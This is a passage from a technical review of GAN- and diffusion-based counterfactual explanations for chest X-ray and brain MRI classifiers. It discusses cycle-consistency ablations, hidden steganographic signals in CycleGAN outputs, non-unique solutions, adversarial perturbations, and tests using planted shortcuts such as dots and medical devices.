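| No cycle term | 0.279 | 0.145 | 0.501 | 0.362 |
| No penalty on map size | 0.267 | 0.160 | 0.311 | 0.212 |
| No classifier term | 0.066 | 0.073 | 0.213 | 0.145 |

Removing the cycle-consistency term reduced the match on brain scans by about a quarter, roughly as much as removing the size penalty. On the synthetic images, where the task was to change the colour of an object, the size penalty mattered far more than the cycle-consistency term. The classifier term mattered most on both datasets, which is unsurprising because the discriminator in this design is trained only to tell whether an image looks real and is not given the target class. Every version kept the adversarial loss.

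This is the most direct evidence on the cycle in medical images, but it is limited. The reference set has only twelve people, and the difference between two scans taken years apart shows how disease and ageing changed a brain, which may not be what a classifier with 74% accuracy responds to. The result suggests that the cycle helps the generator depict the disease, but it remains unclear whether the cycle also makes the explanation more faithful. The size of the effect may also differ in other designs. A generator that adds a map to the scan keeps most of the patient's anatomy automatically, whereas Singla and colleagues' generator has to redraw the whole film from a compressed code, so it would probably lose more anatomy without the cycle.

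Oh and colleagues included the cycle for a different reason. Their discriminator ignores the target class, so they wanted another term that would push the generator to produce different maps for different targets. *Learn-Explain-Reinforce* (2021), which uses the same kind of generator, goes further and calls the cycle imperative for avoiding mode collapse, in which the generator produces much the same output for every target. The ablation supports this only weakly. A drop of a quarter seems more consistent with worse maps than with nearly identical ones, and the classifier term also penalises a map that suits the wrong target.

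Experiments on everyday images disagree about how much the cycle loss improves image quality. The paper that introduced CycleGAN, *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017), reports that removing either the adversarial loss or the cycle loss made results substantially worse. Keeping the cycle loss in only one direction often made training unstable and caused mode collapse, mostly in the direction without it. *TransGaGa* (2019), which translates between human and cat faces and between horses and giraffes, still produced plausible images without the cycle loss, with comparable scores in perceptual studies, but the pose no longer reliably matched the input. Its several other losses may have maintained the image quality. Similarly, on chest X-rays, removing the reconstruction terms left FID about the same, but the images lost the pacemakers.

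A more recent experiment uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. In *Cycle Diffusion Model for Counterfactual Image Generation*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one to produce brain scans for a given age and sex, then fine-tuned it briefly with a cycle term. They tested it on 50 scans by requesting the same brain 10, 30 or 60 years older or younger. Fine-tuning cut the average age error, measured with a separate age-estimation network, from 9.7 to 7.9 years. The share of scans with the correct sex rose from 82% to 86%, and FID stayed about the same (90.1 before, 91.9 after).

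The gain can't be credited to the cycle alone, because fine-tuning also added 2,000 training steps and two more denoising losses. The experiment also has no classifier to explain. Huang and colleagues added the cycle partly to preserve each person's anatomy, but their measurements hardly test this, because sex is the only property they checked that should have stayed the same, and many other people's brains would pass that check.

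### When the more realistic image explains less

In Singla and colleagues' comparison, the plain CycleGAN produced the most realistic images but changed the classifier's decision only about half the time. They trained it on 2,000 films that the classifier scored above 0.9 and 2,000 that it scored below 0.1, rather than on films sorted by diagnosis. This gave CycleGAN an advantage, because the two sets already reflected the classifier's decisions. Even so, when the original film scored below 0.4, the average score of CycleGAN's "positive" version stayed under 0.5. However, CycleGAN had less training data than their own explainer, which had 25,000 to 30,000 films per finding.

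Mertes and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing a CycleGAN with and without their classifier term. Their criterion for success was also less strict, since the classifier only had to predict the other class. On 2,972 test films, the version with the classifier term changed the prediction in 94.68% of cases and the ordinary CycleGAN in 37.75%. The classifier term worked better on films labelled normal (99.77%) than on films labelled pneumonia (87.19%), perhaps because it is easier to add cloudiness to a clear lung than to draw the lung that the cloudiness hides. The ordinary CycleGAN changed the prediction for only 34.58% of normal films and 42.43% of pneumonia films.

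A network trained to turn one class into the other often fails to change the prediction, probably because small changes are the safest way to satisfy its objective. A film that has hardly changed still looks real, and the second generator can easily recover the original from it. Some of the radiology residents who viewed Singla and colleagues' CycleGAN images said the images were almost identical to the originals.

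When Singla and colleagues removed the classifier term from their explainer, FID got slightly worse in five of the six comparisons. The ablation therefore doesn't support the idea that this term improves validity but makes the images less realistic. CycleGAN's better FID must come mostly from other differences, such as the smaller changes it makes to images or the design of its generator.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues report a more extreme case on photographs of faces. They trained a version of *DISSECT* with only the adversarial loss. Its FID was 7.4, far better than the full version's 42.1, but the correlation between the requested score and the classifier's actual output was zero, compared with 0.84 for the full version. This is expected because nothing in the objective involves the score. Selecting by FID alone would have favored the version that does not explain the classifier.

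A smaller network trained with the full objective had an FID of 51.0, and a detector trained to tell its images from real ones was right 99% of the time. The correlation with the requested score was still 0.82. Plainly artificial images can thus shift a classifier's output toward the requested score almost as well as realistic ones. Some minimum image quality seems necessary, though, since a still smaller network, with an FID of 111, had a correlation of zero.

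The same detector was right only 49% of the time on the full version, but its precision and recall were both zero, so it must have given practically every image the same label. It may have failed to train, so its low accuracy is little evidence that the images pass for real.

### What the three measures miss

FID compares whole sets of images, so shuffling the counterfactual images among patients would not change it. Singla and colleagues' formula for the comparison with CycleGAN has a further weakness, because it compares the original films with the counterfactual images made from them. A generator that returned every film unchanged would therefore get a perfect score of zero. Removing the effusions would worsen the score somewhat, because the features come from a network pretrained on MIMIC-CXR and presumably register disease.

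Validity, by contrast, rewards any change that moves the score, including invisible noise. It also covers only one of the classifier's 14 outputs. An enlarged heart and an effusion often occur together, and a counterfactual image that flips both decisions counts as a success for each.

Device preservation is the only one of the three measures that compares each image with its own original, but it covers very little of the patient. The ribs, for example, could change shape without affecting it. It also relies on the same imperfect detector as the training objective, so the generator may partly learn to draw whatever the detector classifies as a pacemaker. Singla and colleagues ran a broader check without the detector, using the features of a separate network to compare each counterfactual image with its original. The image made with the context-aware loss was closer to the original than the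 one made with the plain L1 loss for 79% of films with a pacemaker and 87% of films with other hardware. This comparison is relative, so it doesn't show whether either image was close enough to the original.

One of their supplementary tests connects device preservation with faithfulness. They took 300 films that showed a pacemaker and that the classifier had labelled positive for an enlarged heart, masked the pacemaker, and filled the gap from the surrounding tissue. The classifier's output changed by only 0.03 on average, so it largely ignores pacemakers for this finding. Yet the detector could no longer find the pacemaker in about half of the counterfactual images. Detector errors account for some of these. The rest show a change that has almost nothing to do with the classifier's decision, yet they can still count as valid and realistic.

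Using all three measures together doesn't solve the problem. The adversarial examples from the first section flipped almost every decision. They would also leave every pacemaker where it was, and their FID would probably be low because the films look the same as before. They would therefore do well on all three measures without showing a radiologist anything.

### Treating the goals as competitors

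All of these objectives sum their terms with fixed weights, so whoever trains the generator decides in advance how much realism to give up for a more certain change of decision. *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* (Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta and colleagues, 2022) leaves that choice open. It extends Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser's search for the best compromises between plausibility, the size of the change and its effect on the classifier's output.

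Their method starts from a trained GAN that can alter an image through a list of attributes. A search algorithm tries changes to these attributes and scores each resulting image on all three objectives. It keeps an image only if no other is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For a chest X-ray with an effusion, the search might keep an image with a faint change that barely flips the classifier's decision, a very convincing healthy chest that needed large changes, and several images in between.

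Del Ser and colleagues argue that users learn more about the classifier from such a portfolio than from a single image, and they use it to look for biases and for gaps in the training data. They demonstrated it on six tasks with images and three-dimensional data. If one of the selected images flips the decision with a small, medically meaningless change, an auditor has found a weakness that a single, highly realistic counterfactual image might have hidden. But the search can only find changes that the GAN's attributes can express, so a marker in the corner of the film would go unnoticed unless one of the attributes controlled it. Faithfulness is also not among the three objectives, so an image can be selected even if half of what it changes is irrelevant to the classifier.

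## Wrong changes that satisfy every term

A generator can minimize every term of its objective and still produce changes that do not affect the classifier's decision. This can be checked by hand in a small invented example.

Suppose a hospital collects equal numbers of healthy and diseased chest X-rays. Every diseased X-ray shows the same opacity, a cloudy patch in the lung, and no healthy one does. Tubes appear in 20% of the healthy X-rays and 80% of the diseased ones, always in the same place. Nothing else differs between the two sets. The classifier responds only to the opacity, so a faithful counterfactual of a healthy X-ray would add the opacity without adding or removing a tube.

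The discriminator penalizes a generator that does this, because only 20% of its images have a tube, compared with 80% of real diseased films. The best discriminator gives a film with a tube a probability of 0.8 of being real and a film without one a probability of 0.2. GANterfactual's form of the adversarial loss is then −1.00, while a generator that matched the real films exactly would reach the minimum of −1.39. All the other terms are already zero, so training pushes the generator only to change the tubes.

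A second generator adds the opacity and also swaps the tubes, removing the tube from films that have one and adding one to films that don't. 80% of the resulting images have a tube, the same share as in real films with the opacity. The reverse generator removes the opacity and swaps the tubes back, which restores every film exactly. The classifier changes its decision every time because the opacity has been added. The self-reconstruction term is also zero, since a network that can detect the opacity can return films that already have it unchanged. This generator therefore scores better on the objective than the faithful one. But in every counterfactual image a tube appears or disappears along with the change in the lung, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the classifier relies on tubes.

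Giving the discriminator the classifier's score, as Singla and colleagues do, doesn't help. The classifier gives high scores to films with the opacity, which are the diseased films, so 80% of the films in the top bin have a tube, compared with 20% in the bottom bin. The discriminator rejects the faithful generator for the same reason as before. Even if the classifier put 10% of each class in the wrong bin, regardless of tubes, the shares would be 74% and 26%.

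### What a penalty on distance changes

Zhao adds a direct penalty on the difference between the input and the output, reasoning that the generator would otherwise tend to alter the whole image. This penalty discourages swapping the tubes, but it also discourages changing the opacity.

Suppose the tube covers 600 of a film's 65,536 pixels and changes each by 0.3, while the opacity covers 10,000 pixels and changes each by 0.2. Averaged over the film, the change is 0.0027 for the tube and 0.031 for the opacity. The faithful generator's adversarial loss is 0.39 higher, so the penalty needs a weight of about 140 before swapping the tubes gives the higher total loss. At that weight, the opacity alone adds 4.3 to the loss. Leaving the film unchanged would add only 3.4, from the classifier term's maximum of 2 and an adversarial loss 1.39 above its minimum. Training would therefore stop the generator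 from producing any counterfactual before it stopped the swapping.

A heavier classifier term would bring the opacity back. But if the penalty and the classifier term are both much larger than the adversarial loss, the objective approaches the direct pixel search from the first section, whose lowest-loss solution is invisible noise. Someone tuning the weights could also recognize the right balance only if they already knew that the tubes are irrelevant.

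A mild penalty can favour a third generator. Swapping changes the tube in every healthy film, which is more than is needed to satisfy the discriminator. The third generator adds the opacity to every film but draws a tube on only three quarters of the films without one. Of 100 healthy films, 20 already have a tube and 60 gain one, so 80 again end up with a tube.

The reverse generator should now remove the tube from 60 of those 80 films and leave it in the other 20, but the two groups look the same. Any mistakes it makes raise the cycle-consistency term. The first generator can prevent this by also shifting a few pixels by one grey level in each film where it draws a tube. The reverse generator can then use this mark to distinguish the groups, and the term falls to almost zero.

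| Generator | Images with a tube | Adversarial loss | Cycle-consistency term | Classifier term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds opacity only | 20% | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds opacity, swaps tubes | 80% | −1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds opacity, draws tubes on three quarters of films without one | 80% | −1.39 | Almost 0, but only with a hidden mark | 0 |

### Hidden signals in generated images

Trained CycleGANs do leave such marks. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes one trained to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, using about 1,000 images of each kind. One photograph showed a pattern of black dots on a white roof. The roof was solid grey in the generated map, yet the second generator restored the dots precisely. Amplifying the generated map's contrast revealed a fine pattern, absent from the real map, in areas that had looked empty.

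They then added random noise to the maps before converting them back to photographs, and measured how much the reconstructions changed. The effect was close to its maximum once the noise reached a standard deviation of 3/256, about three grey levels, which is too faint to see. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across the image had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in a faint, fine-grained signal rather than in the visible streets and buildings.

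The two generators had in effect learned a shared code. Chu and colleagues made two separate edits to a photograph of a field, each adding a tree in a different place, and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, the second generator drew both trees. They also used gradient search to find faint signals that, when added to an unrelated map, made the second generator produce almost any photograph they chose.

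This search is an adversarial attack on a generator instead of a classifier. It looks for an input that makes the second network return a chosen image, and the cycle-consistency term has a goal of the same form. Training with that term therefore resembles a continual attack in which the second generator also adapts to make the attack easier. Consistent with this, the signal needed to produce a given photograph shrank as training went on. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites the result as an example of a model satisfying its loss without learning the intended task.

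Chu and colleagues attribute the hidden signal to a difference in complexity, since many photographs correspond to the same map. Removing a disease creates a similar imbalance, because an effusion has a height and an outline that a clear lung does not show. The cycle-consistency term still requires the generator to make the effusion recoverable. In Singla and colleagues' design, the reconstruction uses the film's original score, which may indicate how severe the effusion was but not its shape. A hidden signal may also explain why pacemakers are missing from many of their counterfactual images, because a pacemaker stored this way could reappear in the reconstruction without being visible in the counterfactual.

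Hidden signals can also appear without a difference in complexity. In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) found signs of them when a CycleGAN translated between two computer-generated actors performing the same actions, where each image has exactly one counterpart.

Designs with a single generator have the problem too. *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (Gao, Wei and colleagues, 2021) examined StarGAN, which edits faces by taking the desired attribute as an input, much as Singla and colleagues' generator takes a score. When StarGAN added glasses to a face, the wrinkles and moles disappeared, but almost all of them came back when it removed the glasses. Even if the second request was for a different change, the output tended to revert to the original face, so the hidden signal could override the request.

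In *Focus on Content not Noise*, Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) used a CycleGAN to generate microscope images of cell nuclei from masks that mark where the nuclei should be. In one case the generated image showed only one nucleus, yet the second generator recovered the whole mask from it almost perfectly. They suggest that missing nuclei hardly affect the discriminator, because an image with few nuclei looks as real as one with many. Similarly, a chest X-ray without a pacemaker looks as real as one with a pacemaker.

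### Attempts to remove the hidden signal

The obvious remedy is to corrupt the signal between the two generators, so that only visible content helps the reconstruction. Bashkirova and colleagues did this by adding random noise to the generated image before the second generator mapped it back. They also tried an extra discriminator that sees the original and its reconstruction together and has to tell which is which.

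To measure how much a reconstruction depended on hidden information, they replaced every colour in the generated map with the nearest colour from a fixed palette, which removes faint signals, and recorded how much the reconstruction error rose. For street scenes from a video game, the error rose by 27.4 with an ordinary CycleGAN, 9.2 with noise and 11.4 with the extra discriminator. For aerial photographs, the increases were 21.8, 12.3 and 7.5. The versions with the extra discriminator also gave the cycle-consistency loss a much smaller weight, which may account for part of their improvement.

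The translations themselves improved much less. On the street scenes, adding noise raised the average accuracy per class from 22.6% to 24.0%, while a network trained on matched pairs reached 40.4%. Noise helped more with the two actors, cutting the translation error by about a third. Removing the hidden signal makes the reconstruction depend on what is visible in the translation, but the translation can still be wrong.

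Utz and colleagues compared three remedies on images of nuclei: their own filter, a denoising network and added noise. The filter uses the same mathematical transform as JPEG to delete the upper half of the frequencies before the image is translated back. They used each version's images to train a network that detects nuclei, then tested that network on real images. On the more varied of their two datasets, with a strict criterion for a match, the F1 score (which penalizes both missed and false detections) was 43.3% with an ordinary CycleGAN, 67.4% with the filter, 62.4% with the denoising network and 44.5% with noise. The results with noise varied widely between the three runs.

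Utz and colleagues saw no hidden signal with the filter, and only a reduced one with the denoising network. But every version generated nuclei that differed from the original mask. They therefore paired each generated image with its reconstructed mask, which matched the image much better than the original mask did. A counterfactual method can't do this, because its image has to match the patient's actual film.

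Not every kind of damage works. Gao and colleagues blurred, flipped and rotated the generated faces during training, but the generator still satisfied the cycle-consistency term without drawing the details. Flips and rotations probably leave most of a hidden signal intact, and a generator trained with blur may be able to use a coarser pattern. Gao and colleagues also considered requiring the generator to return a face unchanged when no edit is requested, but report that this stops it from making edits at all. The X-ray generators are trained with the same requirement, called the self-reconstruction term, and still change their films, so whether it prevents edits probably depends on its weight and on the other terms.

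The proposed solution passes the fine detail of the input directly to the last layers of the generator and adds a discriminator for fine detail. This could help preserve the edges of a pacemaker, but it would also pass along the fine texture of a diseased lung.

None of these remedies would affect the generator that swaps all the tubes, because it doesn't need a hidden signal.

### Tumours added and removed to match the target set

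In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) tested what happens when a feature is more common in one set of training images than in the other. They translated FLAIR brain scans into T1 scans. FLAIR and T1 are types of MRI that show the same tissue with different contrast. A correct translation neither adds nor removes a tumour.

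They used 1,700 slices of synthetic scans, half of them with a tumour, and set 300 aside for testing. For the CycleGAN, half of the FLAIR training slices showed a tumour in every run, while the proportion among the T1 slices ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They compared the CycleGAN with two methods trained on matched pairs of FLAIR and T1 slices. The first was a conditional GAN, whose discriminator receives the input along with the output. The second had no discriminator and minimised the L1 distance to the correct T1 slice. They trained each method at all 11 proportions, which gave 33 models.

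A small classifier with 80% accuracy labelled the translated slices as healthy or not, in place of a doctor. For the CycleGAN, the share labelled as having tumours rose with the proportion of tumours in the target training set. It would have stayed constant if the composition of that set had no effect. A model trained on only healthy T1 slices removed tumours, and a model trained on only T1 slices with tumours added them to healthy brains, sometimes in places where they were hard to spot.

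The conditional GAN's labels were more stable, but its pixel error still varied with the proportion of tumours. The L1 model was the least affected and failed mainly when it had to translate a tumour after training on none. After training on only tumour slices, it could still translate healthy ones, probably because every slice with a tumour also contains healthy tissue.

The classifier's labels understate the effect. In some examples, it labelled all 33 translations of a slice correctly, even though the tumour faded in translations from models trained on few tumours and grew in those from models trained on many.

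The comparison disadvantages the CycleGAN, because only its source and target sets had different proportions of tumours. The conditional GAN and the L1 model trained on the same pairs, so comparing them is fairer. That comparison also suggests that the adversarial loss made the output depend more on the mix of training images. The classifier's errors make the individual percentages unreliable, but they are unlikely to have produced a steady trend across 11 models.

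Cohen and colleagues concluded that doctors should not interpret translated images without tools to verify the translation, but did not object to using such images as extra training data. A counterfactual image is supposed to add or remove the tumour, so the concern is that the translation may also change any other feature whose frequency differs between the two sets of images. Patients with a serious disease are often older than healthy people, have more tubes and are more often X-rayed lying down. Because these differences come with the diagnosis, a larger dataset would contain them too.

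### Many solutions to the same objective

Equal proportions don't solve the problem either. If half of the healthy films and half of the diseased films have a tube, the faithful generator and the one that swaps the tubes both reach the minimum of every term.

Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, prove that this ambiguity is general. As before, let G turn a diseased film x into a healthy one y, and let F do the reverse. Let φ be a reversible rearrangement of the diseased films that leaves their distribution unchanged, such as swapping the tubes when half the films have one. If G and F satisfy the adversarial and cycle-consistency terms perfectly, then so do

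G′(x) = G(φ(x)) and F′(y) = φ⁻¹(F(y)).

Since φ(x) has the same distribution as x, G′ produces the same images as G, equally often, but assigns them to different patients, so the discriminator can't distinguish the two generators. Cycle consistency also holds, because F′(G′(x)) = φ⁻¹(F(G(φ(x)))) = φ⁻¹(φ(x)) = x.

Conversely, any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one such rearrangement, so there are as many solutions as rearrangements. If the distribution has any continuous variation, for example in size or brightness, there are infinitely many solutions.

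The proof doesn't cover a classifier term, but adding one would not remove the ambiguity. G′ produces the same set of images as G, so if the classifier gives the desired output on every image from G, it also does so on every image from G′. GANterfactual's self-reconstruction term doesn't remove the ambiguity either if the generator can distinguish the two classes, because the generator can then return films of the target class unchanged and rearrange only the others.

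Moriakov and colleagues do analyse an "identity loss", but their formula compares each image with its own translation, which makes it a penalty on distance. With a weight of α on this penalty, they show that

L(G′, F′) ≤ max(C, 1) · L(G, F) + 2α · E‖φ(x) − x‖,

where L is the full loss and C is the largest factor by which φ⁻¹ can stretch the distance between two images. The last part depends on how far φ moves the average image. For the tube above, that is 0.0027 per pixel, so a rearrangement that swaps only tubes adds very little to the loss.

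Networks can learn such rearrangements in practice. Moriakov and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits from the same collection. The natural solution is to leave each digit unchanged, but the network learned to swap some of them, for example turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s.

They also translated between T1 and FLAIR brain scans, and computed the loss again after mirroring the outputs from left to right. Without the distance penalty, mirroring raised the loss only from 0.83 to 1.01, although it reduced the signal-to-noise ratio, measured against the correct scans, from 24 to 26 decibels to about 15. With a penalty weight of 10, mirroring raised the loss from 0.46 to 2.31. The penalty thus made the difference in loss much larger, but the signal-to-noise ratio of the unmirrored scans improved by less than one decibel.

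The network got the orientation right even without the penalty. It had connections that pass image detail directly from its early layers to its late ones, which the digit network lacked. Moriakov and colleagues suspect that a network's architecture strongly influences which solution it learns. If so, generators that add a change map to the original film should be safer than those that redraw the film from a compressed code. Moriakov and colleagues still advise against using CycleGAN to translate between substantially different kinds of medical image.

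*Deep learning-based transformation of H&E stained tissues into special stains* reports an error of this kind. It describes networks that turn an image of tissue with the standard stain into an image with a different stain. A CycleGAN trained for this confused the basement membranes of kidney tubules with their brush borders, which are on opposite sides of the same cells. The researchers avoided such errors by training on exactly aligned pairs of images.

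More recently, researchers have looked for conditions that leave only one solution. One approach divides both sets into matching groups and compares them group by group. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) extends this approach to flow matching, which moves one distribution gradually into another. In the tube example, the discriminator would compare films generated from originals with a tube only to real films with a tube, and do the same for films without one. The swapping generator would then fail and the faithful one would pass, even at 20% and 80%. But someone has to suspect the tubes beforehand and label them in every film.

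Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, prove that one matched pair is enough to identify the correct translation if each part of the input affects only a small part of the output, in a pattern the theorem specifies. They tested this by translating digits into digits rotated by 90 degrees. CycleGAN had an error of 0.60 and often turned one digit into another, while their method had an error of 0.20. They used ten pairs to translate drawings into rotated photographs of shoes.

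The theorem assumes that the correct translation turns one distribution exactly into the other. With tubes in 20% of healthy films and 80% of diseased ones, the faithful generator doesn't do this, so the theorem doesn't apply. The matched pair is also a problem because it would have to show the correct counterfactual for this particular classifier, which is what the user is trying to find out.

Counterfactual methods still rely on cycle consistency. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* uses it, and also warns that a generator with too few constraints can produce irrelevant explanations.

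### Decisions changed by an invisible perturbation

The generator that swaps tubes at least adds the opacity, which is the real reason for the new decision. A generator can also change the decision without showing the reason. Suppose the classifier's score depends on something other than the opacity. The generator clears the opacity to satisfy the discriminator and changes the score with a pattern too faint to see. Validity is then 100%, the image looks real, and the reader wrongly concludes that the opacity mattered.

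High validity can't rule out wrong changes, because it is measured with the same classifier the generator was trained against. Ma and colleagues' attacks changed a chest X-ray classifier's decisions with invisible perturbations, and Chu and colleagues' generator produced nearly invisible signals despite its discriminator. Neither experiment involved a counterfactual generator, so they show that the error is possible but not how often it happens.

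Zhao argues that the discriminator makes it hard to fool the classifier and cites two works in support. One is *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*. As the title indicates, training with a discriminator can still produce adversarial examples.

A second classifier offers a partial check. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021) reports that tiny changes resembling adversarial attacks often score well on common quality measures. It proposes testing counterfactual images on a separately trained classifier, the "oracle", because a perturbation tailored to the first classifier is less likely to fool the second. In its experiments, realistic changes scored better on the oracle test than tiny ones.

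*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) applied this check to images from a diffusion model. For most of the classifiers being explained, the oracles assigned well under half of the images to the intended class, even though the classifiers themselves had changed their decisions. The exception was a classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks, at about 70%. The study concludes that the method had mostly produced adversarial examples. These results show that training a generator on real images doesn't by itself prevent the problem, although the study used neither medical images nor GANs.

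The oracle's output is hard to interpret when a classifier relies on a shortcut. The faithful counterfactual for the imagined classifier that responds to the corner marker still shows the fluid. An oracle that responds to the fluid will correctly keep its original classification, so the faithful image fails the test. The image with swapped tubes passes because any oracle that detects the opacity will match the classifier's output. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* cautions that the score may reveal more about the oracle than about the model being explained.

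For images with several labels, the same work proposes a separate oracle for each label to measure which other properties have changed. An oracle for tubes would detect the swapping, but again only if someone had thought to check for tubes.

Another check is to compress the counterfactual image as a JPEG and rerun the original classifier. Mild compression leaves an opacity in place but damages a faint, fine-grained pattern, so a sharp fall in validity would suggest that the decision depended on something the reader couldn't see. The original film should be compressed and classified again too, since compression alone may shift the score. A classifier may also rely on fine texture, so a fall would not prove that the pattern was meaningless.

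Training could also include the filter, but the filter would have to come before the classifier as well as the second generator. Utz and colleagues filtered only the second generator's input, which in a counterfactual method would leave the classifier vulnerable to invisible perturbations.

Kelly and colleagues avoid what they call "generator-induced confounding effects" by not using a generator. In methods that use one, the tubes and the opacity both survive compression, so this check would also miss the swapping. To expose it without suspecting tubes in advance, researchers need a test on a classifier whose target they already know.

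## Tests on classifiers whose answer is known in advance

A classifier with a known training target is a positive control that tests whether an explanation method recovers that target. Suppose researchers train a classifier on X-rays in which only an opacity separates the two classes, with tubes equally common in both. Its counterfactual images should add or remove the opacity. If they also add or remove tubes, the generator is changing something the classifier had no reason to learn.

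A method could pass this test by showing an opacity for every classifier. The researchers therefore also need a permuted-label classifier, which they train on labels shuffled among the films so that a film's label is unrelated to its content. This classifier still gives different films different scores, but only because of chance patterns in the shuffled labels. If its counterfactual images also show an opacity, finding one in the positive control's images is weak evidence that the method works.

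A classifier trained to detect effusion may respond to the fluid, to a marker in the corner or to the heart outline that the fluid hides, so knowing what it was trained to detect is not enough to know which features it uses. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by planting an artificial mark, or by choosing films so that the classes differ as little as possible apart from the intended feature. They can also add the mark to a film and check that the classifier's decision changes.

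### A planted dot and two classifiers

Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, ran such an experiment with cycle-consistent generators. They took pneumonia films from the collection that Mertes and colleagues had used and drew a black dot, 9 pixels in radius, at the centre of most diseased films and a few healthy ones. They then trained one classifier in the ordinary way and another with Group-DRO, a debiasing method. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all films, which encourages the classifier to use the dot. Group-DRO measures the error separately for diseased and healthy films with and without the dot, so a classifier that relies on the dot does badly on the rare combinations. The debiased classifier was more accurate on those combinations. This suggests that it relied less on the dot, and the evidence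 doesn't depend on any generated image.

For each classifier, they trained a CycleGAN with a classifier term. They repeated the experiment on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, with effusion as the disease and real medical devices in place of the dot. In their selection, 91% of the X-rays with effusion and 9% of the healthy X-rays showed a device.

Their measure, the Spurious Correlation Latching Score (SCLS), uses a separate network d that detects the dot or device:

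SCLS = |d(x) − d(x′)|

If d's output for a film falls from 0.95 to 0.05 after the change, the score is 0.90. A score near zero means the generator left the dot or device unchanged.

| Measure | Dot, ordinary classifier | Dot, debiased classifier | Devices, ordinary classifier | Devices, debiased classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLS | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Average change in the classifier's output | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
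| Structural similarity to the original | 98.0% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 98.4% |
| L1 distance from the original | 7.68 | 7.86 | 4.93 | 5.68 |

The two classifiers score almost the same on the usual measures but clearly differ on the SCLS. In the published examples for the ordinary classifier, the changes centre on the dot, and the lungs hardly change. The dot even grows in a healthy film that already has one. In the examples for the debiased classifier, the lungs change and the dot stays. Since the two generators had the same design and used the same films, the difference most likely comes from the classifiers.

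The debiased classifier provides the harder test. A generator that ignored the classifier and imitated healthy films would also remove most dots, so the high score for the ordinary classifier proves little by itself. By the published counts, 78% of the diseased films and 10% of the healthy ones have the dot, although the dataset description gives 90% for the diseased films. To match the target set exactly, a generator would have to add or remove the dot in at least 68% of films. With an accurate detector, that would give an SCLS of about 0.68, whereas the score for the debiased classifier was 0.12.

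The pressure that favours swapping tubes in the invented example was therefore too weak to move most of the dots. This may be because Kumar and colleagues used U-Nets, which have the direct connections that Moriakov and colleagues' digit network lacked, or because the objective used to train those U-Nets also favours small changes. Kumar and colleagues did not test these components separately.

This is good evidence that a cycle-consistent generator can follow the classifier, but a high-contrast dot that is always in the same place is an easy case. The device scores are less certain because the device detector had an AUC of only 0.82, compared with 1.0 for the dot detector. The remaining 0.12 may reflect the generator or some reliance on the dot that Group-DRO failed to remove. Kumar and colleagues intended the SCLS to measure a classifier's reliance on a shortcut, which requires a faithful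 generator. When it isn't known what a classifier relies on, a high score could come from the classifier or the generator.

*DeCoDEx* (Fathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) later used an artefact detector to steer a diffusion generator on CheXpert, so that it changed the signs of effusion but not the artefacts. Adding the resulting images to the training data improved classifiers' performance on under-represented groups. However, such an image could mislead as an explanation, because if a classifier relies on pacemakers, steering the generator away from them hides that reliance.

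### Classifiers with more than one cue

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested whether a single counterfactual image can miss a cue, using computer-drawn scenes and a classifier that answers yes if the object is red or the floor is cyan, so either change alone turns a no into a yes. The classifier assigned 98.4% of the images from Singla and colleagues' 2019 explainer to the intended class, but the explainer revealed only one of the two cues. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave it two controls, both made the same change.

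The paper's own method, *DISSECT*, found both cues. A separate network could identify which knob caused each change 100% of the time, compared with 45.3% for the two-knob version of the older explainer. The two objectives are much the same except that DISSECT also requires the knobs to differ, so that requirement most likely caused the improvement.

The same pattern appeared on more than 2,600 computer-drawn skin lesions. The lesion's shape, border, colour and size determined whether it counted as melanoma, but surgical markings were more common on the melanomas. The two-knob explainer produced only one vague change, while *DISSECT* produced separate changes for asymmetry, jagged borders, uneven colour and the markings. The classifier may not use the markings, however, because the lesion alone determines the label. Adding a marking to benign images and recording the classifier's score would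 check this directly.

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart on CheXpert films, after adding a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction to between 0% and 100% of the positive films. They scored an explanation only on test films where the artefact's presence changed the decision, so they confirmed the classifier's reliance on the artefact for each film instead of inferring it from the training data. The score was the share of the artefact's pixels that fell within the 10% of pixels the explanation marked most strongly.

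Two of the six methods compared involve counterfactual images. Gifsplanation alters a film by shifting the code of an autoencoder. Attri-Net uses a GAN-based counterfactual generator to produce a map for each disease, then classifies the film from these maps. Attri-Net and SHAP, a method that estimates how much each region of the film contributes to the score, did best overall. Only Attri-Net produced explanations in which a person could recognise the bright-line artefact.

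Attri-Net's maps are part of the classifier, so its success doesn't carry over directly to generators that explain a separate classifier, and it can't explain a network that a hospital already uses. Its maps also marked signs of an enlarged heart, whereas SHAP tended to mark only the artefact. Sun and colleagues suggest that Attri-Net and the classifier SHAP explained may have reached their decisions differently, so both explanations could be right.

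### Does realism help when the shortcut is known?

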